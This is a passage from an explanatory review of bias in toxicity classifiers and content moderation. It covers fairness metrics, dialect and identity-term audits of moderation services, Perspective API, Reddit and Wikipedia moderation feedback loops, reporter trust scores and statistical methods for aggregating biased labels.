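But an AUC calculated only on comments that mention one group can miss a serious bias. Suppose a classifier gives acceptable comments a score of 0.3 and toxic ones 0.5, but adds 0.3 whenever a comment contains "gay". Among comments with that word, the toxic ones (0.8) still outrank the acceptable ones (0.6), so the AUC is a perfect 1. Yet a harmless comment that contains "gay" (0.6) scores higher than an insult that doesn't (0.5). Dixon and colleagues tried to catch such shifts with a "pinned" AUC, calculated on a sample in which half the comments mentioned the group and half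 came from the whole dataset. They later acknowledged its limitations. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed three separate AUCs.

| Measure | Toxic comments | Acceptable comments | What a low value means | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | Classifier confuses toxic and acceptable comments about the group | 1 |
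| Background positive, subgroup negative | Do not mention it | Mention the group | Harmless comments about the group score too high | 0 |
| Background negative, subgroup positive | Mention the group | Do not mention it | Toxic comments about the group score too low | 1 |

These measures show which way a classifier errs, but like ordinary error rates, they cannot detect bias that the classifier shares with the dataset's labels.

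### One dialect, five datasets

Swapping a single word can't test for bias against a dialect, so Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, compared large collections of tweets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five labelled Twitter datasets, then applied the classifiers to samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who wrote mostly in African American English and 14.5 million by people who wrote mostly in white-aligned English. Software had estimated each user's typical language from their tweets.

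| Who labelled the training data | Type of abuse | AAE tweets marked | White-aligned tweets marked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| US crowd workers | Offensive language | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| US crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Researchers (another team) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
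| Crowd workers, 48% in Venezuela | Abusive language | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Crowd workers, 48% in Venezuela | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

The classifier trained on the first dataset marked 0.1% of AAE tweets as racist and 0.3% of white-aligned ones, the only gap in that direction. Most of the racist examples in that dataset were anti-Muslim, so the classifier was trained on few examples of racism against Black people.

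These rates don't measure errors, because the tweets had no labels to show which ones were really abusive. Classifiers might mark AAE tweets more often because they contain more of the words that all five datasets treat as abuse. To check, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained a particular word, first a reclaimed racial slur and then "bitch". Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. One gap that grew was in tweets containing "bitch", which the last classifier in the table marked as hate speech 2.7 times as often when they were AAE as when they were white-aligned. That figure is misleading on its own, because the classifier marked almost all the other tweets with the word as abusive, so it put over 99% of each group's tweets in one category or the other.

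The two words could explain only about a quarter of the original gap, even if the classifier marked every tweet containing either one. The classifier trained on US crowd workers' labels marked 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones as hateful or offensive, a gap of 13.8 points. The slur appeared in about 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Other words could account for more of the gap, but Davidson and colleagues did not work out which features of AAE the classifiers had picked up.

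The activists' labels come closest to testing whether different raters would reduce this bias. To check an earlier dataset for bias, a researcher had activists relabel 2,876 of its tweets and label new ones from the same collection. The classifier trained on their labels marked fewer tweets as sexist overall, but the ratio between AAE and white-aligned tweets was no smaller. The activists may have shared the first raters' bias. The sampling may also have contributed, because researchers had collected all the tweets by searching for 17 words and phrases. Davidson and colleagues suspect this kind of problem in the US crowd workers' dataset, where the search terms picked up a disproportionate number of AAE tweets.

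### Commercial services in 2024

These early classifiers were research models, and companies might have fixed the same problems in the services they sell. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five such services between March and August 2024 with more than five million queries. The table gives the services' error rates on two of the four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments by real people, in which the abuse is mostly explicit. ToxiGen contains partly machine-written sentences, many of which express hatred without slurs.

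| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable posts marked | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: acceptable posts marked | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
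| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's figure of 33.2% is doubtful because the paper also gives its accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%. Half of the sentences were hateful, so that accuracy would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Some of these errors come from the choice of threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences, but its AUC there was 0.83, so it usually gave hateful sentences higher scores than acceptable ones. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful sentences but also produced more false positives. The overall figures for both datasets also exclude every post on which the human raters disagreed. Real moderation includes those posts, and rater bias is most likely to determine the outcome for them.

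The services' errors were uneven across groups. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 acceptable sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service marked 385 of the 400 as toxic, including at least 185 of the acceptable ones. Such a gap could arise because the sentences about one group are harder to classify, so Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity words within the same sentence. They used 34 pairs of neutral terms, each with one term for a marginalised group and one for a dominant group, in about 35,000 sentence pairs.

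The names of most marginalised groups raised the scores of harmless sentences. The effect was most consistent for LGBTQIA+ terms, which raised scores on average in every service and sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ category. An increase of 0.24 can push a harmless sentence over a removal threshold. Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. Companies had evidently not removed the problem six years after Dixon and colleagues described it.

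Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the services' apparent errors and disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They judged that 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of each service's false negatives were not hateful. An auditor who treats the original labels as correct counts these as classifier errors, though some may be the raters' errors.

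### Five open systems in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) extended this kind of audit to newer systems and more languages. Two of the authors are executives of Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third is a senior adviser to the company. They argue that moderation should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, an approach that Tuteliq uses. They tested none of the company's products, and their test sentences are public.

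The sentences came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which researchers wrote to expose weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. Some are harmless but look like hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. Others express hatred without slurs or swearing. The systems tested were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to screen requests to chatbots.

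| System | English: harmless marked | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless marked | Arabic: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

The false positive rates would be much lower on ordinary posts, because these harmless sentences are deliberately confusing. The guard models were also not designed for this task, so the comparison between languages is more useful. In English, the larger Qwen3Guard model made far fewer errors than the small one, but in Arabic it missed more hate. It also missed 77.1% of the hate in Hindi written in Latin letters. The word list contained Hindi words only in their usual script, so it missed all the hate in Latin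 letters and marked no harmless sentences there either. An audit that reported only false positives would make it look perfectly fair in that form of Hindi.

Sabadin and colleagues compared the systems with native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the native speakers at separating hate from harmless look-alikes. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the systems matched the native speakers because the speakers did poorly themselves, labelling 55% of the harmless look-alikes as hateful.

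The paper also corrects for differences that arise by chance in any audit of many groups. Even a system that treats all languages equally will do better on some than others. With ten languages, 100 test sentences in each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average.

This correction weakens one of the paper's main findings, that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic more than any other language. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, but its largest gap between languages in false positives was 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. For all five systems, the gaps in missed hate are much larger than chance would produce, so the evidence for unequal protection is stronger than the evidence that the guard models over-flag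 some languages more than others.

### Perspective API

Perspective has undergone more such tests than most moderation services, but researchers still cannot explain the biases they found. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, launched it in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included *The New York Times*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, and 29 used it to filter language models' training text. The other 18 were critiques.

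Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. According to the review, however, raters could label a comment toxic for either reason alone, so the classifier learned a broader definition of toxicity than the published one. People may also react differently to the same comment. The review cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, so toxicity does not always drive readers away.

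Little is known about Perspective's raters. The Detox project published some of its workers' demographics, but Perspective's training data later grew to 38 million records and the service to 18 languages, and the review found no adequate documentation of who labelled the data, where the text came from or how the labelling worked. Outsiders can measure how much more often Perspective flags AAE, but without that documentation they cannot tell whether the cause is the raters, their instructions or the choice of text.

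The meaning of a Perspective score is also less clear than that of a score from the Detox attack model, which estimated the share of raters who would call a comment an attack. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores using a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, or odds of 4 to 1. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean odds of 4 to 99, or about a 4% chance. A moderator there who read 0.8 as "80% likely to be toxic" would remove many acceptable comments.

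Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which was reasonable because slang and slurs change, but it gave users no fixed versions to return to and no full record of changes. The review describes work from 2023 that used a later version to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, cutting the number labelled toxic by 49%. The update also changed the order of 37 language models ranked by toxicity. An audit of Perspective therefore describes it only at the time of the test. If a later audit found fewer false positives on AAE, the model might have become better at handling the dialect, or it might have given lower scores to everyone.

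Using Perspective to filter training data can spread its biases. If it over-flags AAE, a developer who removes the text it flags will train a language model on less AAE. Other developers may then build moderation classifiers on that model. A bias that began with Perspective's raters would then appear to come from the base model. Testing the language model with Perspective would not reveal the bias, because Perspective would make the same mistakes in the test as it did when filtering.

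Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with switching to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare future classifiers with those scores, but they will no longer be able to change a word in a sentence and see how Perspective's score changes. The review calls on Jigsaw to release its model versions and labelling guidelines before they are lost. It also notes that Jigsaw published its own tests for bias, so Perspective's faults are better documented than those of more secretive competitors and may not be worse.

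Some of the labels will outlast the service, because Jigsaw released large sets of labelled comments for public competitions. Developers used one of these sets to train toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. These tweets had no human labels either, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in toxicity. A pair of sentences that differ by one word is clearer evidence of bias. The classifier gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68, and gave the same sentence 0.90 when "Muslim" replaced "Christian". A platform with a removal threshold of 0.7 would remove only the second sentence.

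### How much comes from the raters

Audits find large gaps, such as AAE tweets marked at twice the rate of others, but they seldom show how much of a gap comes from raters, sampling or the base model. Studies that swap one group of raters for another isolate the raters' effect and tend to find smaller differences than the audits do. Those differences are not a good estimate of how much raters contribute to the gaps in the audits, because the studies compared men with women, or younger people with older ones, mostly on Wikipedia comments. None compared different groups' labels for the same AAE posts, and their measures and error rates differ too much from the audits' for a direct comparison.

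A swap also detects only biases that the groups do not share. If men and women both mistake 30% of harmless AAE posts for abuse, for the same reasons, classifiers trained on either group's labels will learn the same bias and the swap will show no difference. This is a real possibility because, in the experiments on individual raters, Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts.

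There is good evidence that some over-flagging has nothing to do with how raters label posts. The word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested was not trained on labelled posts, yet it flagged more than half of the harmless English look-alikes. Identity words such as "gay" and "black" caused its false positives and many of its correct detections of hate. A trained classifier can also learn to associate identity words with hate from correctly labelled posts, because of how those posts were sampled. In one dataset that Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used, 85% of the sentences containing neutral names for marginalised groups were labelled as hate.

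No one has measured how much raters contribute to dialect bias in classifiers. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a classifier on the same tweets, one with labels from people who knew the likely dialect and one with labels from people who saw only the text, and comparing the copies' false positive rates on AAE. Sap and colleagues collected both kinds of label in 2019, but for only 1,351 tweets.

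## What platform records show about reports, removals and reverts

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose which posts people judged. On a working platform, a post gets a label only if someone comes across it and decides to act, and often only if a moderator then agrees. A classifier trained on these records learns from all of those choices, and once it is running it can influence which posts people look at next.

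### Posts that nobody reviewed

Suppose two posts are equally abusive, and one viewer in 1,000 reports posts of that kind. If 10,000 people see the first post, it will get about ten reports. If 200 people see the second, there is an 82% chance that nobody will report it. A classifier trained on reports would treat the first as abuse and the second as acceptable. Dividing reports by views corrects for audience size but not for who is in the audience. Abuse posted in a group that enjoys it may get thousands of views and no reports.

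Moderators also miss most violations. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied 97 of Reddit's largest communities in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. They trained classifiers on comments that moderators had removed, set them to catch 99% of violations, and had crowd workers check a sample of the comments the classifiers flagged. A violation meant breaking one of eight norms that most large Reddit communities share, including those against personal attacks, bigotry, and abusing or criticising moderators. The researchers estimated that moderators had removed only 4.9% of violating comments in 2016–17 and 10.5% in December 2020. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove misogyny, vulgarity and inflammatory political comments. The eight norms came from earlier removals, so the estimates leave out any abuse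 that moderators generally tolerate.

Developers have nevertheless used removals as training labels. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes 100 classifiers, one per subreddit, each trained on comments that moderators had removed and an equal number of random comments that were still up. Park and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the comments still up at that time were violations, so about 6% of the "acceptable" examples were probably mislabelled.

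A bigger problem is that the other 94% are too easy to classify. Most comments never come to a moderator's attention because they are plainly harmless. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) used logs that the moderators of 49 subreddits had chosen to make public. The logs list the comments that moderators reviewed and approved, which outsiders normally cannot identify. Approved comments had more swearing, anger and toxicity than unreviewed ones, and in these respects were closer to the removed comments.

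Samory trained simple word-based classifiers to separate removed comments from unreviewed ones. Their median accuracy was 74% on that task but only 58% at separating removed comments from approved ones. They classified 46% of the approved comments as acceptable, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. Classifiers trained on approved comments instead of unreviewed ones reached 66%. Subreddits that publish their logs may tolerate rougher language than most, so the figures could differ elsewhere. But any classifier that learns what is acceptable from random comments will be trained on few heated arguments that a moderator chose to leave up.

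Old removals also stay in use for years. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a moderation system built on 70,000 comments from seven subreddits, taken from a collection of removals that ended in February 2017. Moderators were removing about one violation in twenty when those labels were created.

### Who reports, and why

Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, who had recently flagged posts. Participants flagged partly because they believed the site would be better for all if everyone did so. They knew little about how platforms assess flags, and some platforms tell them almost nothing. YouTube, for example, thanks users for a flag but does not tell them the outcome.

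Other people report for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues cite research on gamers who flagged teammates they blamed for a loss, and on celebrity fans who organised on Weibo, a Chinese social network, to report posts criticising their idols. Coordinated reports can also be justified. Taylor Swift's fans, for example, reported nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes of her on X.

Coordination makes the number of reports misleading, and a classifier that only counts reports cannot distinguish coordinated reports from independent ones. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, and viewers are ten times as likely to report a violating post as an acceptable one. If we ignore the viewers who don't report, each independent report multiplies the odds of a violation by ten, so three reports raise the odds from 1 to 999 to about even. But if three friends have agreed to report whatever one of them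 reports, their three reports provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance of a violation is about 1%.

Changing the reporting form might help, but there is little evidence yet. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) randomly assigned 2,936 US participants to one of 54 versions of a form. Showing the platform's guidelines made the process seem more transparent, and a text box made people feel they had more of a say. Participants also wanted protection against false flags and information about whether reviewers were politically neutral. The experiment did not test whether any version produced more accurate or less partisan reports.

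The European Union instead requires platforms to handle reports from selected organisations before those of ordinary users. Under Article 22 of its Digital Services Act, national regulators accredit these organisations as "trusted flaggers" for a particular area of illegal content. An organisation must show that it is competent and independent of the platforms, and it can lose its status if its reports are inaccurate.

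Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers when there were 46. One said that accreditation had taken six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work. Workloads had grown since then, but resources had not. Reporters therefore still select themselves, but they are now organisations with enough staff to apply. Priority handling also covers only their areas of expertise, so reports of other harms wait in the ordinary queue. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a legal scholar's concern that public authorities acting as trusted flaggers could use platforms to censor speech indirectly. The interviews did not test the accuracy of the organisations' reports.

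### Moderators' politics on Reddit

Subreddit moderators are volunteers with wide discretion over what to remove. *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024) is an interview with Justin Huang of the University of Michigan about his team's study of more than a hundred subreddits. The team examined more than 600 million comments, according to *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024). They found that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. Reddit leans left on average, but Huang said the bias was "not limited to any one side".

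Moderators' political bias is only one possible explanation for one-sided removals. If a subreddit's users share its moderators' views, they may report opposing comments more often, so the moderators see more of them. The labels would then be one-sided even if moderators judged every reported comment fairly. People who argue with a hostile majority may also be ruder, which would justify some of the extra removals. Enock and colleagues could rule out these explanations by comparing the same insult aimed at each party, but removal records rarely allow that comparison.

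*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that subreddits with similar written rules, such as "Be civil", applied them differently. It trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's deleted comments, then used each classifier to score how strongly particular expressions were associated with deletion there. The same method could test whether naming one party raises a comment's score more than naming the other, but not whether the deletions were justified.

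Combining decisions from many communities can reduce the influence of any single team of moderators. *Crossmod* (2019), a system designed after interviews with 11 moderators, does this with a group of classifiers trained on past removals from different subreddits. Like majority voting, this approach keeps any bias that most teams share. Crossmod's developers tested it on simulated live conversations from two large subreddits. Such a test cannot measure how a tool changes moderators' decisions over months of real use, and therefore how it changes the labels available for training the next version.

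### Reverts and anonymous editors on Wikipedia

The best evidence of that feedback comes from Wikipedia. Most language editions let people edit without an account, and volunteers have long distrusted these anonymous editors. To help volunteers find vandalism, a system called ORES estimated how likely each edit was to be damaging. Some of its training labels came from volunteers who could not see who had made the edit. For the rest, the developers assumed that edits by established editors were harmless.

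*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied RCFilters, a tool that puts a coloured mark beside edits with high ORES scores, on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Edits just above a threshold should be almost the same quality as edits just below it, so any jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the mark. At the lowest threshold, "maybe damaging", the chance of a revert rose from about 5.6% to 17%. At the next, "likely damaging", it rose from about 25% to 47%.

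A model trained on those reverts would learn partly from the old model's predictions. Out of 1,000 edits just above the lowest threshold, editors reverted about 170, but they would have reverted about 56 without the mark. The new model would treat the 114 extra reverts as examples of damage. Many of them may be vandalism that volunteers would otherwise have missed, so feedback can improve labels as well as distort them. But the extra reverts are not independent evidence that the old model was right, and they would make it look more accurate in a test that used reverts as the standard.

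The marks affected some groups more than others. The table gives average revert rates above and below a threshold. A user page is an editor's profile, which newcomers often don't have.

| Threshold | Editor | Reverted without a mark | Reverted with a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
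| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At both thresholds, the marks narrowed the gap between unregistered and registered editors, because volunteers began to catch more edits by registered users. But among registered editors, they widened the gap between those without a user page and those with one from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

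TeBlunthuis and colleagues also counted reverts that a third editor undid, as a sign that the revert had been unfair. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone this way fell from 3.1% to 2.8% at the "likely damaging" threshold. They interpret this as evidence that the marks made reverts fairer. But some of those third editors could also see the marks and may simply have trusted them.

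In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) trained a newer system directly on reverts, using 8.6 million edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022. They tried to clean the labels by filtering out "edit wars", in which editors repeatedly undo each other's work. About half of the reverted edits in these disputes may be good-faith attempts to remove vandalism. The filter dropped any edit that undid an earlier one and was then undone by the next.

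The table compares how often each model marked edits by anonymous users and by registered users. It also gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a model scores a reverted edit above one that editors kept.

| Model | Anonymous edits marked, relative to registered | AUC, all edits | AUC, anonymous edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 20.0 times as often | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| New model, with information about the editor | 9.5 times | 0.88 | 0.79 |
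| New model, without it | 3.1 times | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| New model, trained only on anonymous edits | 2.1 times | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Volunteers reverted anonymous edits 7.9 times as often as registered users' edits, and Trokhymovych and colleagues treat this ratio as the ideal. By that standard, the version with information about the editor is the fairest, because its ratio of 9.5 is the closest to 7.9. But the 7.9 ratio may reflect volunteers' suspicion of anonymous editors. In the RCFilters data, volunteers reverted unmarked anonymous edits near the lowest threshold about three times as often as registered users' edits with similar scores. Worse editing probably doesn't explain this difference. ORES tends to overestimate the damage done by anonymous editors, so among edits with the same score, the anonymous ones should be slightly less damaging on average.

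The apparent loss of accuracy in a fairer model is doubtful for the same reason. Leaving out information about the editor lowers the AUC from 0.88 to 0.84, but the AUC measures how well a model predicts reverts, including unfair ones. Whether the editor was anonymous was the most influential feature in the model, and a rule that marks every anonymous edit achieves an AUC of 0.75 by itself. Some of the drop may occur because the model is worse at predicting volunteers' bias. Measuring the real loss of accuracy would require a test set labelled by people who didn't know who made each edit.

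Fairness and accuracy do not always conflict. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) reports that a new vandalism detector for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, is both fairer and more accurate than the current one.

### Weighting reporters by their record

Platforms can try to correct for unreliable reports by giving more weight to users whose earlier reports proved right. *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* (Morris, 2018) reported that Facebook had begun to score its users' trustworthiness from zero to one. Boing Boing quotes Tessa Lyons, the product manager responsible, as saying, "People often report things that they just disagree with." She explained that Facebook might give more weight to someone whose earlier report a fact-checker had confirmed than to someone who reported articles indiscriminately. *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it’s top secret* (CJR, 2018)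 reported that the score was one of thousands of signals and that Facebook kept its criteria secret.

A simple score of this kind estimates the chance that a user's next report will be upheld:

(upheld reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

A user with 18 of 20 reports upheld scores 19/22, or 0.86, and one with 3 of 20 upheld scores 4/22, or 0.18. Adding 1 to the upheld count and 2 to the total keeps the score from jumping to 0 or 1 after a single report. A new user starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 if the first report is upheld.

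"Upheld" only means that the platform's reviewers agreed with the report. The user with a score of 0.18 may report anything they dislike, or may have made 20 valid complaints, 17 of them about insults that the reviewers did not recognise. In the second case, the user's score is low because of the reviewers' bias. If the platform then gives the user's reports low priority, fewer of them reach a reviewer and the user has little chance to raise the score.

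The score also doesn't account for what people choose not to report. Someone who correctly reports abuse of their own party but never reports abuse of the other can have a perfect record. Giving that person's reports more weight makes individual labels more accurate, but it also makes the full set of labels more one-sided.

Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, proposed a more sophisticated method called Detective. It estimates two things about each user: how often they flag fake stories, and how often they leave genuine ones alone. The process repeats every day or at some other fixed interval:

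1. Stories spread, and some of the users who see them flag them as fake.
2. For each user, the algorithm randomly draws a plausible pair of accuracy rates, based on their record so far. The draws vary more for users it knows little about.
3. It uses these rates to estimate the chance that each story is fake, and takes into account how many more people would see it.
4. It sends the highest-priority stories to an expert, and the platform blocks those that the expert labels fake.
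5. It updates its estimates of users' accuracy from the expert's answers.

Suppose a user ignores 90% of stories and, among those she assesses, flags 80% of the fake ones and 5% of the genuine ones. Overall, she flags 8% of fake stories and 0.5% of genuine ones, so her flag multiplies the odds that a story is fake by 16. If she does not flag it, the odds fall by only about 8%, because she probably never assessed it. A flag from someone who flags everything leaves the odds unchanged, and a flag from someone who is usually wrong lowers them.

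The random draws give users with poor or short records an occasional chance to have their flags checked, which a fixed score might not. But Detective treats the expert's answer as the truth, so an expert's bias would also distort its estimates of users' accuracy. It also assumes that a user is equally accurate about every story, so a partisan who spots only the other side's fake stories gets one average rate for both sides. Other methods estimate raters' accuracy without an expert, from how the raters agree with one another, but they also rely on assumptions.

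Outsiders can seldom check how well any of this works, because platforms publish very little data on flags. A researcher would need to know who saw each post, who reported it and what the reviewers decided. Reddit shows a subreddit's moderation log only to its moderators, unless they share it, and only for 90 days. The Digital Services Act created a public database of platforms' reasons for restricting content, but it omits reports that led to no restriction. X publishes the ratings behind Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections. Wikipedia publishes its full history of edits and reverts, but the history does not show who looked at an edit and decided to leave it alone.

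## What theory says can be recovered from biased labels

Developers often have to work with biased labels because they have no others. Statisticians have had methods for inferring correct answers from flawed ones since at least the 1970s, and some of these methods work without anyone checking the labels. Each method works only if its assumptions about how the errors arise are true. Here, the correct answer is the label that the platform's rule, or another standard the developer has chosen, would give.

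### Why more raters leave some error

Suppose a comment's correct toxicity score is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rater answers yes (1) or no (0), and half of them say yes, so the average rating is too high by 0.2. This average error is the bias. The variance, *V*, measures how widely single ratings scatter around their own average, and here it is 0.25. The correlation, *c*, measures how far raters make the same errors as one another, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give the expected squared error of an average of *k* ratings as:

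bias² + *cV* + (1 − *c*)*V*/*k*

Only the last term shrinks as raters are added. If *c* is 0.1, the squared error falls from 0.29 with one rater to 0.14 with three and 0.0875 with ten, but it never falls below 0.065, of which the bias contributes 0.04 and the correlated errors 0.025. Recruiting raters with different blind spots could lower the correlation, but adding more of the same kind would not. Majority voting can do even worse if most judgements share the bias.

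Amin and colleagues asked participants to guess what percentage of a group, such as women, would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then compared the guesses with the answers of at least 50 members of that group. For women's judgements, averaging more guesses reduced the error quickly at first and then hardly at all. The guesses also tended to be too low. The researchers could measure this bias only because they had the group's own answers. With only the guesses, they could have calculated how much the guesses varied, but not how far their average was from the truth.

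### Estimating each rater's reliability

A more ambitious approach estimates how reliable each rater is and gives the better ones more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for errors in patient records. Their method describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each correct answer. For yes-or-no labels, the table comes down to two numbers: the share of acceptable posts the rater wrongly marks and the share of violating posts the rater misses. Nobody knows these numbers or the correct labels at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating one and the other:

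1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each post's label.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the current guesses to estimate that rater's error rates, and estimate the overall share of violating posts.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the chance that each post is violating.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives the formula for weighting the votes. For each possible label, the algorithm adds the logarithm of that label's overall frequency to the logarithms of the probabilities that each rater would give the answer they gave if that label were correct. It then picks the label with the highest total. Suppose a careful rater marks 90% of violating posts and 10% of acceptable ones, so a mark from her multiplies the odds of a violation by nine. Two careless raters each mark 60% of violating posts and 40% of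 acceptable ones, so a mark from either multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If both careless raters mark a post and the careful one does not, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9, or one quarter, so the algorithm follows the careful rater's answer even though the other two disagree with her.

This helps when biased raters are a minority of the pool but a majority on a particular post. A vote among that post's three raters would produce the wrong label, but the algorithm can use their records on other posts. MACE, a simpler successor introduced by Hovy and colleagues in 2013, assumes that a rater either knows the correct answer and gives it or answers from a fixed personal habit, such as always choosing "toxic". It estimates how often each rater answers from habit.

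Both methods assume that raters make their errors independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model, and describes the model as a very useful simplification. A shared bias violates the assumption, as would happen if five raters judged the same 1,000 posts and three of them mistook harmless posts in African American English (AAE) for abuse.

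| Number of posts | Correct label | Label from three biased raters | Label from two accurate raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Violating | Violating | Violating |
| 200, all in AAE | Acceptable | Violating | Acceptable |
| 600 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The majority vote marks 400 posts as violating. Judged against those labels, the three biased raters appear to have made no errors, and the two accurate raters appear to have missed 200 of the 400 violations. The algorithm therefore treats the biased raters as error-free, and step 3 changes nothing. Starting from a better guess would not help, because the correct labels fit the method's assumptions worse than the wrong ones do. The correct labels imply that three raters independently made the same 200 mistakes, while the wrong labels imply that only two did. MACE would also favor the wrong labels for this reason.

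Estimates of real raters' error rates can have the same problem. Wich, Widmer and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Abusive Language Datasets*, calculated confusion matrices for four datasets. On the Wikipedia personal-attack comments, the average worker marked 8% of non-attacks as attacks and missed 22% of attacks, as judged by the workers' own majority vote. A worker who correctly disagreed with the majority was therefore counted as wrong.

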